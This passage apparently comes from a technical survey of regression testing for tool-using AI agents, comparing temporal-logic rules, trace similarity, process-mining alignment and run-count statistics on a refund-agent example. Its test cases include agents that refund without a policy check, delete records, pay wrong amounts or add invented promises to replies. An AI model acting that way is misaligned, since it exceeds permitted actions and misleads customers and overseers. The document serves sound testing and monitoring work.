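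In R, a dependency edge runs from `get_order` to `refund`, because the lookup returned the 40 dollars that the agent paid. D lacks this edge because the agent took the amount from the order number, which the customer had supplied. The graph shows both the wrong amount and its cause. But R has no dependency edge from `check_policy` to `refund`, because the answer "refund allowed" is not an argument of the refund. This connection, the most important one for the policy, appears only as a sequential edge, which an unrelated lookup between the two calls would remove.

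Graph edit distance counts the changes to nodes and edges that turn one graph into another. Yang and colleagues include a normalised version as a baseline:

similarity = 1 − distance / (|V₁| + |V₂| + |E₁| + |E₂|)

Here |V| is the number of nodes in a graph and |E| is the number of edges. With only sequential edges, R has four nodes and three edges, and A has three nodes and two edges, so the denominator is 12. If every change counts as 1, the distance is 3 and the similarity is 0.75.

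The edits behind this distance are odd, though. Removing `check_policy` takes four changes: deleting the node and its two edges, and adding an edge from `get_order` to `refund`. Deleting `get_order` and its edge and renaming `check_policy` to `get_order` takes only three. A developer who read those three edits in a test report would look for the wrong mistake.

Yang and colleagues' own measure, Action Graph Similarity, compares only the models' choices among optional tools. A tool counts as mandatory for a task if every successful model called it, and as optional otherwise. This suits the detection of copied habits, because the task itself forces successful models to share some calls. A regression test should instead give mandatory calls more weight, since omitting one is usually worse than omitting an optional call. The definition would also wrongly classify the policy check as optional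 if even one successful model had skipped it.

The other two parts of the measure each describe a run with a short list of numbers, called a feature vector. The first vector records how often the agent reads data after changing it, looks something up before a change, and retries a tool after an error. The second records how often calls reuse earlier results, how long the longest chain of such calls is, and how many results are used by several later calls.

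Cosine similarity then compares two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching entries of two vectors, adds the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result depends on the proportions among the features but not on their overall size. An agent with the rates (0.2, 0.2, 0) and one with the rates (1, 1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1, although the second checks its work five times as often.

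R and A also have a cosine similarity of 1 on the first vector. Both runs have a lookup directly before the refund, no lookup after a change and no errors. The vector doesn't record that one lookup was a policy check and the other wasn't.

Even unrelated agents can score high on Action Graph Similarity. When Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks, the lowest overall score was 71.5%, so a score of 80% means little without a comparison. The measure did work for its original purpose in a controlled distillation experiment. It rated the trained model as more similar to its teacher and less similar to an unrelated model than before training, whereas the baseline measures, including graph edit distance, rated it as more similar to both.

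### Text measures and real equivalence

The loosest approach treats a run as text. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, and a program compares the vectors by their cosine. Texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors even when their wording differs, but two refund notices that differ only in the amount may also get very similar vectors. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, BERTScore, which compares texts through embeddings of their words, ranged only from 0.889 to 0.951 across the 18 models.

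*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such measures track real equivalence. The system runs workflows in which several language-model steps build on one another. While a verifier checks one step's output, Sherlock starts the steps that follow. If the verifier revises the output, Sherlock must determine whether the new version is equivalent to the old one. If it isn't, the later work is useless. Checking equivalence with a language model takes two to three seconds, whereas a similarity measure takes less than 0.05 seconds.

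Ro and colleagues compared five measures with a language model's judgements of equivalence. Two of them, ROUGE-L and BLEU, were developed to evaluate summaries and translations. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence of words, and BLEU uses short word sequences that both texts share. AST similarity compares the grammatical structure of program code. The table gives each measure's AUC, the probability that an equivalent pair gets a higher similarity score than a non-equivalent pair. Random guessing would give 0.5.

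| Measure | Following instructions | Tool use | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.687 | 0.717 | 0.516 | 0.262 |
| Jaccard | 0.740 | 0.620 | 0.577 | 0.237 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.828 | 0.877 | 0.557 | 0.349 |
| BLEU | 0.723 | 0.618 | 0.533 | 0.230 |
| AST | 0.589 | 0.712 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

On tool tasks, the measures distinguish equivalent answers from different ones tolerably well, and ROUGE-L does so well. On code, they are little or no better than guessing. Ro and colleagues describe the mathematics results as near chance too, but the four text measures are clearly worse than chance there, since equivalent answers tended to get lower similarity scores than different ones. One possible reason is that a corrected solution can repeat nearly all of the wrong one and change a single number, while two right solutions may use quite different words. Sherlock therefore uses ROUGE-L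 only for instructions and tool tasks, and always discards the later work after a revision in code or mathematics.

These results cover the outputs of single steps, not whole traces, and the tool tasks came from one benchmark. Some of the judge's labels may also be wrong. Still, the mathematics result is a reason for caution at a refund desk, where one wrong number can make an otherwise identical run fail.

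In Yagubyan's study, six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, and a program scored every run for correctness by checking the required tools, the key arguments and the final reply. When the traces of a model's runs of a task had an average pairwise edit similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. The overlap of arguments didn't predict correctness. The correlation was 0.12, which could easily be due to chance.

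Arguments can still matter, because most of the differences in these tasks were harmless, such as another search phrase or date format. The correlation between edit similarity and correctness was also modest, at 0.32, and some of it follows from the definition of correctness, which included using the required tools. Finally, the study compared runs with each other, not with an approved reference, so an agent that skips the policy check in all ten runs can still have a perfect edit similarity across them.

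### Alignment with a set of permitted traces

Every measure described so far can penalise a correct run for taking a different route from the reference. Alignment, a technique from process mining, compares a run with the whole set of permitted traces and looks for the changes with the lowest total penalty that would turn the run into one of them. *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, describes alignment as the current standard for comparing logs with process models.

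Most of the methods in that review use models that spell out the permitted routes. De Leoni, Maggi and van der Aalst, in *Aligning Event Logs and Declarative Process Models for Conformance Checking*, instead align logs with declarative rules such as response and precedence. De Giacomo, Maggi and colleagues, in *On the Disruptive Effectiveness of Automated Planning for LTLf-based Trace Alignment*, extend the idea to every LTLf formula. For a trace t and a formula φ, the cost is

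cost(t, φ) = the smallest d(t, t′) among all traces t′ that satisfy φ

where d counts insertions and deletions. Keeping an event costs nothing, and adding or deleting one costs 1.

The alignment cost is zero exactly when t satisfies φ. If t satisfies φ, it is already a permitted trace, and keeping every event has zero cost. Conversely, if the cost is zero, the repair has changed nothing, so t is the permitted trace that the program found. Alignment therefore always gives the same pass or fail result as a rule checker, and for a failing run it also gives a distance and a repair. This equivalence depends on every insertion and deletion having a positive cost, so a team that changes the costs shouldn't set any of them to zero.

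De Giacomo and colleagues find the lowest-cost repair by running the trace and the rule's automaton side by side. Keeping an event advances both, deleting one advances only the trace, and adding one advances only the automaton. The table applies this method to B and the automaton for the precedence rule. Each cell gives the lowest cost of reaching the state at the top of its column.

| Events of B processed so far | waiting | checked | violated |
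|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `get_order` | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `refund` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `check_policy` | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| `email` | 2 | **1** | 0 |

Leaving B unchanged costs nothing but ends in "violated". The cheapest accepting state is "checked", at a cost of 1. Two repairs reach it:

- Delete `refund`, which leaves `get_order`, `check_policy`, `email`.
- Add `check_policy` before the refund, which gives `get_order`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `check_policy`, `email`.

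Both results also satisfy the other two rules, so satisfying the whole refund policy takes only one edit. The first repair leaves the customer without her money. If the test for order 118 also includes `F refund`, only the second repair passes with one edit. Moving the refund to its place in R takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

A harmless extra lookup breaks no rule, so it doesn't increase the alignment distance, but it always lowers edit similarity. However, any weakness in the rules also weakens alignment. For example, an agent that never makes a refund has an alignment distance of zero under the three policy rules, because they hold vacuously. If the rules permit only one trace, the alignment distance is the insertion-and-deletion distance to that trace. A team without formal rules can compare a trace with several approved reference traces and take the smallest distance, which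 gives some of the same tolerance for different routes.

The cost doesn't measure how serious a violation is, since a deleted record and a missing email each add 1. Weighting deviations differently helps, but *Context-Aware Trace Alignment with Automated Planning* (Acitelli, Angelini and colleagues, 2022) argues that any fixed cost ignores the circumstances of a deviation. For the refund agent, a missing policy check matters more before a $5,000 payment than before a $5 one.

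A repair does not always describe a mistake by the agent, because the log could be wrong. *In System Alignments we Trust! Explainable Alignments via Projections* (Sommers, Sidorova and van Dongen, 2025) gives an example in which a deliverer rings a doorbell but the log does not record it. An ordinary alignment may then add the ring as a missing event, even though it took place. The same can happen with agents when a script performs a required check without logging it. The paper proposes relaxed alignments, which help to separate the trustworthy parts of the log and the model from the rest.

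Alignment takes more time than evaluating a formula. De Giacomo and colleagues computed alignments with general planning software, which searches for the sequence of actions that reaches a goal with the lowest total penalty. They tested it on a real business log with 16 rules. For traces of 101 to 128 events, their faster planner took an average of 2.66 seconds per trace, compared with 5.88 for de Leoni and colleagues' older, specialised method. For traces of 3 to 50 events, which probably covers most agent runs in a test suite, the specialised method was much faster, at 0.15 seconds compared with 2.47. Casas-Ramos, Lama and Mucientes have since reported that their method, DeclareAligner, significantly outperforms earlier ones.

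## What rules and similarity each detect on the same changes

The table shows the results of the policy rules and the similarity measures on the six runs of the changed refund agent. The similarities and match modes use only tool names. Google calls the "superset" mode any-order. The alignment costs refer to the three policy rules.

| Trace | Difference from R | Three policy rules | Edit similarity to R | Match modes that accept it | Alignment cost |
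|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no policy check | fail (precedence) | 0.75 | subset | 1 |
| B | refund before the check | fail (precedence) | 0.50 | unordered, superset, subset | 1 |
| C | two extra lookups, harmless | pass | 0.67 | in-order, superset | 0 |
| D | pays 118 dollars instead of 40 | **pass** | 1.00 | all five | 0 |
| E | stops before the refund | **pass** | 0.50 | subset | 0 |
| F | deletes the order at the end | fail (absence) | 0.80 | in-order, superset | 1 |

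Only run C is acceptable. The three rules classify runs A, B, C and F correctly but wrongly accept D and E, as the bold verdicts show. Adding the existence rule `F refund` and a rule about the refund amount makes all six verdicts correct.

None of the match modes does as well. If the comparison includes arguments, strict mode and in-order mode both reject D, but each makes one mistake. Strict mode rejects the harmless run C, and in-order mode accepts F, which deletes the order. These results show what kind of mistake each approach makes, but they don't predict how often either would be right on real logs, because the six runs are hand-picked.

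### Why no similarity threshold works

A team that uses edit similarity as a test has to choose a threshold below which a run fails, but no threshold accepts C and rejects all five bad runs. C passes only if the threshold is at most 0.67, while rejecting F requires one above 0.80. A and D also pass at any threshold that accepts C. Counting a changed argument as half an edit lowers D only to 0.875, still well above C.

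The raw distances have the same problem, so normalisation isn't the cause. C is two edits from R, while A and F are each one edit away. Edit distance counts changes without regard to their effects, so two extra lookups add more distance than one deleted record.

Dividing by the trace's length adds a second problem, because a mistake counts for less in a longer trace. One forbidden `delete_record` call after 49 correct calls leaves the similarity at 0.98, while one harmless extra lookup in a four-call test lowers it to 0.80. A team that uses a threshold of 0.9 for its whole test suite would accept the deletion and reject the lookup. The rule `G ¬delete_record` fails on any trace that contains the deletion, regardless of length.

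Alignment can be diluted in the same way if a tool reports it as a score. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes the usual formula, called fitness, as 1 minus the ratio of the alignment cost to the worst possible cost. The refund policy permits an empty trace, so the worst repair of the 50-call run is to delete every call, at a cost of 50, and the fitness is again 0.98. Unlike edit similarity, fitness gives C a score of 1.00, so a team can reject everything below 1.

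A high similarity score is also weak evidence that the agent finished its task. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of mapping and spatial-analysis tasks, agents performed 68% to 83% of the required operations but solved only 12% to 33% of the tasks. The two measures had a correlation of 0.99 across models, so closeness to the reference ranked the models well. A regression test has to judge individual runs, which is harder because one wrong operation can spoil the result.

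### The same problem in a larger refund desk

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk mainly to test language models as judges, but the data also helps compare rules with similarity. A correct run has six calls: identify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, pay or escalate to a person, and reply. A program inserted one error into each run, producing 50 altered runs for each of six error types. A checker with eight rules then tested the altered runs.

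The next table gives the checker's results. The similarities follow from the edits Mohammadi describes and were not part of the study. The last column counts a changed argument as half an edit.

| Error | Caught by the eight rules | Similarity, tool names | Similarity with arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | **0 of 50** | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
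| Pays without checking eligibility | 50 of 50 | 0.83 | 0.75 or 0.83 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 50 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stops before acting or replying | 50 of 50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | **0 of 50** | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The first row favors similarity over rules. The desk's written procedure requires the agent to read the policy, but none of the eight rules does, so the checker accepted all 50 runs. A comparison with the correct run would have revealed the missing call.

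In the last row, similarity falls to 0.92 both when the agent invents a promise and when it only rewords a truthful reply, so the score doesn't distinguish the two. The checker's rules detect neither change because they don't cover the text of the reply.

Mohammadi also had a real model, the older Qwen2.5-14B, handle 60 requests. The rules and a check of the outcome accepted 47 of these runs. In 17 of the 47, the agent escalated the case without checking eligibility. These runs seem acceptable, because the procedure requires the eligibility check only before the agent moves money. But each run lacks one of the six reference calls, so its similarity is at most 0.83. A similarity threshold strict enough to catch the agents that didn't read the policy would therefore also flag these 17 runs.

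### Strict matching for a required policy lookup

LangChain recommends strict matching when a policy lookup is required. Strict matching correctly rejects A and B, but it also rejects C. The precedence rule rejects A and B and accepts C.

After finding that the eight refund-desk rules missed the agent's failure to read the policy, Mohammadi wrote a ninth that required the six calls in the reference order. It caught all 50 missed errors and raised no false alarms on the 100 correct scripted runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real-model runs that the other rules had accepted. In most of those 27, the model escalated a case more than once, and in two it identified the customer twice. A looser version that allowed extra calls, like Google's in-order mode, still flagged the 17 runs without an eligibility check.

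The ninth rule worked perfectly on the scripted runs because all the correct ones came from the same script. A developer who tests a strict match only against the reference run, or against small variations of it, can easily make the same mistake. A rule for the actual requirement would be

`¬(issue_refund ∨ escalate) W get_policy`

This rule also catches all 50 errors, because those agents paid or escalated without ever reading the policy. It allows repeated escalations after the policy lookup and doesn't require an eligibility check. Mohammadi didn't test this rule, so the number of real runs it would flag is unknown.

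Real agents' tool calls often fail a strict match with the reference. *EO-Gym* (2026), a test environment for agents that analyse satellite images, reports that GPT-4.1 mini matched the reference exactly in 36.5% of cases and in any order in 69.7%. In about a third of cases, the model used every reference tool but changed the order or added calls. The match rates don't show how many of those changes did harm.

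*GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for spatial analysis, describes robustness to non-destructive extra steps, such as data validation, as an advantage of in-order mode. But the mode allows destructive extra steps too, as F shows.

LangChain's advice makes more sense for a workflow with only one acceptable sequence. LangChain recommends matching for well-defined workflows with known expected behaviour. A precedence rule is the better test for an agent that may choose its own lookups.

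### Changes that nobody foresaw

A rule checks only what its author thought to require or forbid, while a similarity score changes whenever the recorded sequence changes. Suppose a new prompt makes the refund agent send every customer a 20-dollar voucher after the refund email. None of the three rules mentions `issue_voucher`, so they all still pass, but edit similarity falls from 1.00 to 0.80 in every refund test. A developer who sees the same extra call throughout the test report will probably look into it.

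*From Admission to Invariants* (2026) proves this advantage for agents whose behaviour changes over time. If neither a trace from when the agent was approved nor a later trace with different behaviour contains a forbidden action, then no mixture of the two contains one, so the enforcement rules are never triggered. But the measured deviation from the approved behaviour can take every value from zero up to that of the later trace. The paper illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent gradually changes how often it uses six tools.

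The paper's conclusion that no rule-based system can separate the early and late traces is too strong. LTLf can describe any single finite trace exactly, so some formula always separates two traces that differ after event mapping. The theorem applies to the rules a team already has. In practice, the team may not know which other rule it needs.

Rules can catch some unforeseen changes if they list what is allowed:

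`G(get_order ∨ search_kb ∨ check_policy ∨ refund ∨ email)`

This formula accepts C and rejects both F and the voucher. But it also rejects any run that calls a useful new tool until someone adds that tool to the list, and it can't detect an unforeseen use of a permitted tool. For example, if the agent starts refunding every order twice, its runs still pass the formula and the three original rules.

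Another remedy is to turn each discovered failure into a rule. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) uses the failed cases from each evaluation round to create new or stricter rules, and adds those cases to the regression suite. This should stop the same mistake from recurring unnoticed, but someone still has to discover it the first time. Similarity can help with that, particularly when rules hold vacuously, as they do for E. Its similarity of 0.50 shows that half the reference calls are missing.

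However, a difference from the reference isn't necessarily a fault. *RADE* (2026), a framework for updating language-model systems safely, measures drift as the share of test requests for which the new version chooses a different type of outcome, such as answering instead of escalating. The framework treats these requests as cases to inspect, because an update can also improve outcomes. Trace similarity seems most useful in the same role, flagging changes like the voucher for inspection even though the marketing department may have requested it.

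### More references and different weights

Supporters of similarity can reply that C scores badly only because the team has a single reference. *DynSTEER* (2026), a paper on a system for evaluating agents, similarly criticises existing evaluators for penalising legitimate approaches that differ from a single reference path. The team could approve C as a second reference and use the higher of the two similarities. C then scores 1.00, and a threshold of 0.9 correctly rejects A, B, E and F.

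The improvement doesn't extend far beyond the approved runs. Consider two new ones:

- Harmless: `get_order`, `search_kb`, `search_kb`, `check_policy`, `refund`, `email`
- Harmful: `get_order`, `get_order`, `search_kb`, `refund`, `email`

The first run searches the help articles twice, and the second skips the policy check. Each is one edit away from C, so both score 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. With only R as the reference, they scored 0.67 and 0.60. Adding a reference can never lower a run's best score, but it can raise the scores of both good and bad runs that resemble the new reference.

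*AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, supports several reference routes and scores each run against the one that fits best. According to its documentation, these scores are optimistic because the toolkit chooses the route based on what the agent did. The documentation also notes that a matching trace doesn't show whether the agent used the results of its calls. For example, an agent could look up the policy, receive "refund not allowed" and issue the refund anyway.

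*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates programming agents, compares each run with an automaton for the task instead of a single reference. Only 35% of its score depends on which of the automaton's states the run reaches. The rest depends on how and when the agent moves through broad stages of the work. One missing policy check would therefore have little effect on the score, though this may be a sensible way to grade the quality of problem-solving.

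A more direct response is to weight the calls differently. The weights below apply to the test for order 118, with R as the only reference. Replacing one tool with another counts as one missing call and one extra call.

| Difference from R | Cost |
|---|---|
| `check_policy`, `refund` or `email` is missing | 10 each |
| Extra `refund` or `delete_record`, or a changed refund amount | 10 each |
| Extra `get_order`, `search_kb` or `check_policy` | 0.1 each |

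C now has a distance of 0.2, while A, D and F each have 10, B has 10.1 and E has 20. Any limit between 0.2 and 10 separates C from the five bad runs, so not every distance has the threshold problem. The team should apply the limit to the distance itself, because dividing by length would reintroduce the dilution.

Whoever chose these costs had to know that a policy check is essential and a deletion is unacceptable. The table is therefore another way of writing the policy, and it has the same weakness as the rules because someone must choose a cost for each new tool. A high default cost for unknown tools would catch the voucher, just as a list of allowed tools would.

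Weighting edits by tool also can't express some simple requirements. An extra email after the refund is harmless, but one before it may announce a payment that never arrives. Both edits add one `email` call, so they have the same weight. For this test, the rule `¬email W refund` rejects the premature email and allows later ones. A developer could make the weights depend on the call's position or on earlier events, but then a rule is easier to write and explain.

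### Runs that look identical after event mapping

When the event mapping keeps only tool names, neither a stricter threshold nor a better formula can separate R from D.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, state this limit formally for agents that store what they learn as notes or skills. A new note can change an agent's later behaviour much as an edited prompt can, so a checker decides whether to keep it. Let r(u) be everything that the checker reads about an update u, and let g be its decision rule. The proposition is

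if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v))

The proposition holds because a function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, even if the checker first recalibrates the values or a developer changes the threshold. Two updates with the same readout may be equally safe, but if they differ in safety, telling them apart requires evidence from outside the readout.

Temporal-logic and similarity checks both use only the mapped trace. If two runs produce the same mapped trace, every formula has the same truth value on both, and both are equally far from R under any distance measure. Adding the refund amount to the mapping separates R from D, but neither check can detect differences that the mapping still leaves out, such as a false statement in the chat or a deletion inside a script.

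In a small simulated world used by Duan and colleagues, an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four updates each earned a reward of 50 in five steps, but two had a safety score of 50 and the other two had 0. A checker that uses only the reward and the number of steps can't tell the two pairs apart.

The researchers also generated pairs of notes for the τ²-bench retail and airline agents. The notes in each pair differed in one instruction, such as a condition that must hold before a tool call. In 168 of the 364 pairs, both notes got the same task reward, but in 28 of those 168 they got different results on a safety check. These pairs came from a deliberate search, so the numbers don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary updates.

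Here the checker read the reward and not the trace, so the result mainly supports examining traces. DoppelVet examines them by searching for an alternative update that has the same readout as the proposed one but differs most from it in visible behaviour. A language model then compares the two runs and judges whether the proposed update is riskier.

The second step is necessary because the distance between two runs is the same whichever of them is the bad one. Duan and colleagues got an AUC of 0.720 when they used only the visible difference to detect harmful updates in the simulated worlds, and 0.970 with the direct comparison using Qwen2.5-32B. But the direct comparison identified the safer note in only 17 of the 28 pairs with different safety results, which is little better than chance.

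A mapping can also create differences that don't matter. If the developers rename `refund` to `issue_refund`, an otherwise perfect run has a similarity of 0.75 to R, the same as A, until they update the mapping. Zhang, Hafez and Alanwar (2026), in *Cross-View Correspondence Is a Measurement Intervention*, argue that such mappings are part of the measurement and need to be tested both for removing differences known to be irrelevant and for preserving differences known to matter. In one of their experiments, a mapping tuned only on harmless examples erased every harmful difference in the test.

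In a simple version of this test for the refund agent, after mapping, R with a reworded email should look the same as R, and D should still look different from R. If the mapping keeps all arguments, the reworded email still looks different. If it drops them all, D looks the same as R. A mapping that keeps order numbers and amounts but drops the email text passes the test, although it also hides a false promise in the email.

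Even with a good mapping, the edits in a test report need careful reading because different edits can explain the same change equally well. Three lists of edits turn R into B, each with a distance of 2: move the check later, move the refund earlier, or replace each of the two calls with the other. Zhang and colleagues compared two standard ways of breaking such ties on 1,586 pairs of differing code and database-query runs, and the two methods disagreed about where the change occurred in 55.9% of the pairs. The precedence rule avoids this ambiguity in B because the violation occurs at a specific call, the refund at position 1.

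### No direct comparison on real regressions

No published study appears to have tested temporal-logic rules and a trace distance on the same set of labelled regressions. Elkoussy and Perez calculated both kinds of score for the same runs, but combined the scores into a training reward and didn't compare how well each detected faults.

*AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) comes closer by running three kinds of check on the same 55 synthetic cases. The first restricts tools and their parameters, the second compares the agent's answer with the tool results, and the third matches the sequence of calls. Each found 10 of the 30 faults, and together they found all 30 and rejected none of the 25 valid cases. Gupta designed each fault so that only one kind of check could find it, so the equal scores are expected. The study used neither temporal logic nor a graded distance.

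The two approaches combine easily in Gupta's framework. For order 118, a developer could require R's calls in order, allow extra calls, forbid `delete_record`, forbid a second `refund` and accept only 40 dollars as the amount. This configuration classifies all six runs correctly. The two prohibitions are the absence rule and the "at most one" rule in another notation, and the required sequence is a match against a reference. But the sequence and the amount apply only to this request, so every other test needs its own.

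A fair comparison would need to count how often each method flags correct runs, as well as how many faults it catches. One of Mohammadi's language-model judges flagged 397 of 400 runs, which gave it a detection rate of 99% even though it couldn't tell good runs from bad ones. Mohammadi therefore compares the share of faulty runs that a judge flags with the share of their correct originals that it flags. For this judge, the difference was about zero.

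That measure would still overstate how well similarity performs if the correct originals were also the references. Every original would have a similarity of 1.00, and strict matching would look perfect, as it did on Mohammadi's scripted runs. The test set would need correct runs that take different routes, like C, and regressions caused by real changes to a model, a prompt or a tool.

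## Regression testing when the agent varies from run to run

Suppose that after a change to the refund agent, one test run is run B, in which the agent pays before checking the policy. The run violates the precedence rule, but one run can't show that the change caused the violation. The old version may have made the same mistake in one run out of fifty without anyone noticing. To find out whether the agent got worse, a team has to run both versions repeatedly and compare how often each breaks the rules and how far each differs from its usual behaviour.

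### How much tool sequences vary

Yagubyan's comparison of repeated runs gives an idea of how much variation is normal. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so every difference came from the models. Two runs of the same task had an average edit similarity of 0.87, a difference of about half an edit in a run of four calls.

| Model | Edit similarity between runs | Distinct tool sequences in ten runs | Overlap of arguments |
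|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.92 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.91 | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.88 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.71 | 3.3 | 0.65 |

Arguments varied more than tools, and fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, so a test that compares complete calls or replies will often fail even if nobody has changed the agent. Similarity was also lower for vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", than for clear ones (0.79 compared with 0.89).

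In 60% of the cases where two runs differed, the first difference came within the first two calls. Yagubyan therefore suggests monitoring only those calls. But even the hard tasks took just three calls on average, so the finding is weak evidence about longer runs. For the refund agent, the payment is the third call, and such a monitor would miss both the wrong amount in D and the deletion in F.

These models are now old, but newer ones vary too. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) ran four models three times on each of 42 database questions. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote exactly the same query all three times for 26 questions, GLM-4.6 for 13, and Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B-Thinking for 11 each. Differently worded queries can return the same data, so these counts overstate how much the runs differ in practice.

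Some of the variation comes from runs that never finish. *ARIA* (2026) describes an agent that tests car infotainment systems. The agent, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran each of six test scenarios five times, and most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error, for instance after too many retries. A test report should count such runs separately, because an agent that crashes before the refund satisfies all three policy rules.

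### How many runs a rule needs

If an agent breaks a rule in a share p of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no violation in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 5%, ten runs are all clean 60% of the time, so a test that short usually misses the problem. With 59 runs, the chance falls to 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A team that sees 59 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is below 5%.

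| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the violation rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Showing that a new version is worse than the old one takes more runs, because chance affects both counts. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for regression tests of agents, gives a standard formula for the number of runs per version:

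n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two violation rates, α is the accepted chance of a false alarm, and β is the accepted chance of missing the rise. The z values come from the normal distribution. For a rise from 2% to 10%, a one-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detection, the calculation is

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.0196 + 0.09) / 0.08² ≈ 106

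Other forms of the formula give slightly higher numbers, so a team should plan for about 110 runs of each version. Fisher's exact test, which is safer when violations are this rare, needs about 125. Detecting a smaller rise takes many more runs, about 900 of each version for a rise from 2% to 4%.

These numbers are valid only if the runs are independent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that independence is doubtful for agents, and that correlated errors make the results look more certain than they are. Fifty-nine runs about order 118 also give an upper bound on the violation rate for that request only, and they can't reveal a mistake that the agent makes only when a customer has two orders.

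A large test suite also produces false alarms by chance. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged agent has a 64% chance of failing at least one. The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Bhardwaj uses, keeps that chance at or below 5%. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

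### Temporal assertions after a change of model

*An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) proposes temporal rules as regression tests for agents with a new model or modified logic. It demonstrates them on a small system from Google's Agent Development Kit, in which a weather agent answers questions about the weather and hands greetings and farewells to two other agents. The demonstration had no strict specification, so the paper supplies three rules. In LTLf, they are roughly:

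- `G(to_greeting → X (say_hello ∧ X to_weather))`
- `G(to_farewell → X (say_goodbye ∧ X to_weather))`
- `G(to_weather → WX (get_weather ∨ to_greeting ∨ to_farewell))`

The first requires the greeting agent to say hello and then immediately return control to the weather agent. The second does the same for farewells, and the third limits what may follow a return to the weather agent.

In the test conversation, the user asked for a greeting and then for the weather in New York. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all three agents, ten runs produced no violations. After llama3.2, a model small enough to run on a laptop, replaced Claude in the greeting and farewell agents, three of the next ten runs violated a rule.

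In a typical failure, the greeting agent said hello but transferred control to itself instead of to the weather agent. It also told the user it had no access to current weather data. When the user asked about New York, the weather agent took over and answered correctly, so a test that checked only the final answer would have passed this run. The monitor reported the exact events at which the first rule failed.

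The counts alone are weak evidence of a regression. If both versions had the same violation rate, all three violations would fall in the second group of ten about 10% of the time. The failure reports are more convincing because they show a specific mistake that a developer can investigate. The experiment also didn't test the second rule, which held vacuously in the runs described because the conversation contained no farewell. And llama3.2 is far weaker than the model it replaced. An ordinary upgrade would probably cause rarer mistakes, which ten runs could easily miss.

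### Stopping early

In ordinary test frameworks, each test either passes or fails. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists checks on the results of repeated runs among the features that agent developers still lack. AgentAssay adds such checks to pytest, a common framework for testing Python programs, and gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

For a single version, the verdict depends on a 95% confidence interval for the pass rate. Suppose the agent must pass at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, the interval is about 79% to 96%, which includes 85%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200 runs, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval starts just above 85%, so the test passes.

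AgentAssay can also stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, using Wald's sequential probability ratio test. The program keeps a running score, the logarithm of how much more probable the results so far would be at an unacceptable violation rate than at an acceptable one. With an acceptable rate of 2%, an unacceptable rate of 10% and the same error limits as before, the test works like this:

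- A clean run changes the score by ln(0.90/0.98) = −0.085.
- A violation changes it by ln(0.10/0.02) = +1.609.
- The version passes when the score falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56.
- It fails when the score rises to ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77.

Nineteen clean runs in a row are enough to pass, and two violations within the first seven runs are enough to fail. The test takes roughly 30 runs on average at either rate, far fewer than 110 per version. Most of the difference arises because the acceptable rate is fixed in advance at 2%, so there is no need to estimate the old version's rate. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same assumption would need only about 40.

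In Bhardwaj's example, a pass rate may have fallen from 90% to 80%. The paper gives an expected 52 runs if the rate hasn't fallen and 34 if it has, but its formulas give about 54 in both cases, so teams should calculate for themselves how many runs they need.

A faulty agent can also pass quickly by chance. An agent that breaks the rule in 10% of its runs has a 14% chance of producing 19 clean runs in a row. That risk may be acceptable if breaking the rule means a late email, but not if it means a deleted record.

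### Comparing distances between versions

A trace distance needs a different test because even the old version's runs don't always match its reference trace. The tester measures how far the old version's runs usually are from that trace, then tests whether the new version's runs are further away. A permutation test makes this comparison without assuming that the distances follow a particular distribution.

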